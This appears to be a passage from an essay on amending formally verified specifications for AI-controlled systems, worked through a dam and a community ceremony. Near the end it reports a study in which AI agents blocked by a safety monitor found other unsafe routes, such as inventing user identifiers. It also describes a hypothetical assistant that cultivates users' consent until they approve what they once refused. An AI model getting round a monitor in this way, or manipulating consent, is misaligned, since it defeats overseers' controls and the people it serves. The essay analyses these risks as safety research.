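Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could look for cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the dam, the system might ask, "It is an ordinary Tuesday and nobody is on the bank. May the dam make a high release?" The community can answer without reading any logic, and the answer rules out the second translation. This is probably the most useful of the auditing ideas, because people only have to judge events they know. The method can't test for a distinction that neither translation makes, such as whether people need time to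 leave after the ceremony, unless someone brings it up.

### Getting the data

The rule now depends on whether a ceremony is under way, so the system needs that information. The operator could install a camera, which the community might find more offensive than the water. The community could hand over its calendar, but it may not want strangers to know the dates. A switch that sends the control room only "yes" or "no" would be simpler.

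If the switch breaks, the measurement is missing again. The engineers could require a signal every hour and phone the community when one doesn't arrive, but that only works if somebody there has agreed to answer.

Elicitation tools could help people explain when a ceremony begins, which may be hours before anyone outside the community would notice. But they can't make the operator pay for the switch. A proposal can easily stall at this point because everyone agrees on the rule but nobody is responsible for supplying the fact it depends on.

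### Redoing the proof

When a specification gains a new rule or variable, the old proof no longer covers all of it. If engineers had to verify everything again after every amendment, the operator would have a reason to refuse small ones. *Compositional* verification limits the work by letting engineers prove properties of separate parts and then combine the results.

Suppose the dam is the middle one of three on the same river. Each has a contract of the form "if aᵢ holds, then gᵢ holds", where aᵢ is what it assumes about the water coming in and gᵢ is what it guarantees about the water going out:

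- The upper dam assumes that the river stays within a stated limit and guarantees to release at most 150 cubic metres a second.
- The middle dam assumes that at most 150 comes in and guarantees to release at most 180.
- The lower dam assumes that at most 180 comes in and guarantees a safe flow through the town below.

The upper dam's guarantee implies the middle dam's assumption, and the middle dam's guarantee implies the lower dam's assumption. So if the river stays within its limit, all three guarantees hold. If each dam's model has 1,000 states, a joint model would have a billion, but the three separate checks cover only 3,000 states.

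Now the engineers add the ceremony, which requires the middle dam to release no more than 20 cubic metres a second while people are on the bank, for up to six hours. In the worst case, 150 cubic metres a second flows in and 20 flows out, so the reservoir has to store 130 cubic metres a second for 21,600 seconds, or about 2.8 million cubic metres. If the controller can always keep that much room free before a ceremony, the middle dam's guarantee becomes stronger without new assumptions, so the proofs for the other two dams still hold. Adding a yes-or-no variable for the ceremony doubles the middle dam's model to 2,000 states, and the engineers have to recheck only those.

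If the reservoir has only 2 million cubic metres of room, the middle dam isn't enough on its own, and the upper dam must hold its release to about 112 cubic metres a second during the ceremony. That changes the upper dam's contract, so the engineers have to redo its proof too. The work an amendment requires depends on how many contracts it changes.

In Ammann's plan, the system that stores the models should check new facts without rechecking the whole database, and accept a change only if it comes with any proof it requires. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that verification will take less effort with repetition, because developers can reuse a good specification for new AI systems. They admit that dividing a proof is harder when a component, such as a neural network that recognises objects, has no formal specification of its own. Researchers are developing ways to infer suitable contracts automatically.

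Some harms can't be captured within any one part of a system. The robotaxis that together blocked streets in San Francisco while waiting for remote workers could each have met a contract about safe distances. Dantas and colleagues note that systems with several AI agents can fail through their interactions, and they found no general method for verifying such systems part by part. An amendment about a shared harm therefore needs a variable that all the parts affect, such as the number of blocked junctions, and probably a change to every contract.

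### Making the change bind

The engineers can test whether the new rule changes anything by running the old and new specifications on the same situations and listing those where the verdicts differ. If the list is empty, the threshold has no effect or the signal never arrives. If it contains the high releases that used to drive people off the bank, the rule works in the model. The community can read such a list, and it would be good to publish one with each amendment.

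The dam must then run on the new version, but the operator could announce the amendment and leave the old controller in place. Ammann says that anyone relying on a certificate needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Cryptographic methods might eventually provide that reason. Until then, an inspector would have to compare the certified version with the one in the control room, and would need the legal authority to enter it.

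A capable agent might also find a way round the rule. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of AI agents carrying out transactions with software tools. A monitor blocked 94% of their unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identifiers. The exact numbers come from a single study in a narrow setting and may not apply elsewhere, but the behaviour would matter at a dam, where an agent forbidden to open the main gate could lower the reservoir through the spillway instead.

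World models have the advantage of letting engineers write rules about results instead of actions. A limit on the flow at the riverbank covers the gate, the spillway and any other outlet in the model, so the engineers don't need a separate rule for each.

Dantas and colleagues warn that a certificate can create an expectation of safety that the specification doesn't justify, which they call the "completeness illusion". A successful amendment could make this worse. After the operator announces that the dam now protects cultural heritage, people may assume that it protects the cemetery upstream as well.

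### When the meaning of a rule changes

The amendment may pass every step and still stop protecting people later, even if nobody changes it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed formal statement of values can keep a highly capable, autonomous AI system reliably aligned with what people care about.

The argument combines three problems: data about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose, some values conflict and have no common scale, and an AI system's own activity can change what the words in its specification mean. To illustrate the third, Spizzirri imagines an assistant that must get users' consent before it acts. Over time it builds such a close relationship with them that they approve things they would once have refused. It still gets explicit approval every time, but the people who wrote the rule had never needed to distinguish free consent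 from consent that the assistant had cultivated.

Spizzirri thinks the known remedies undermine each other. Collecting more data about people's choices doesn't help if the choices express conflicting values. Designers can keep several objectives without ranking them, but the system eventually has to pick one action, and the meaning of the objectives may have shifted by then.

The first two problems are less serious for these rules than for an AI system that tries to maximise human values. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to do more once it has met them. A limit of 20 cubic metres a second is not meant to represent everything the community cares about, and nobody has to derive it from a record of the community's choices.

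The third problem applies in full. Suppose that ten years of the controller's releases have caused silt to raise the riverbed, so that a flow of 20 cubic metres a second now reaches the place where people stand. The rule that once kept them dry no longer does, but the verifier will keep certifying the dam until someone updates the model.

In Spizzirri's account, people can still write specifications, but they fall into the trap when a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs. A fixed specification is often good enough for a limited tool that people monitor from outside, such as a dam controller. Spizzirri's criticism is therefore compatible with amendable models, but it implies that they must actually change in response to what they govern. A rule that people can amend may still go unrevised for decades, as the height limits on collision warnings did. Revision may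 also leave gaps in place, and England's biodiversity metric has been revised many times without gaining a variable for species.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. They want to make the guarantee more reliable by shortening the time it has to cover, but the same deadline could also help if it applied to the specification. If the dam's certificate expired every year, and renewal required the operator to walk the bank with the people who use it, they would see where the water now reached.
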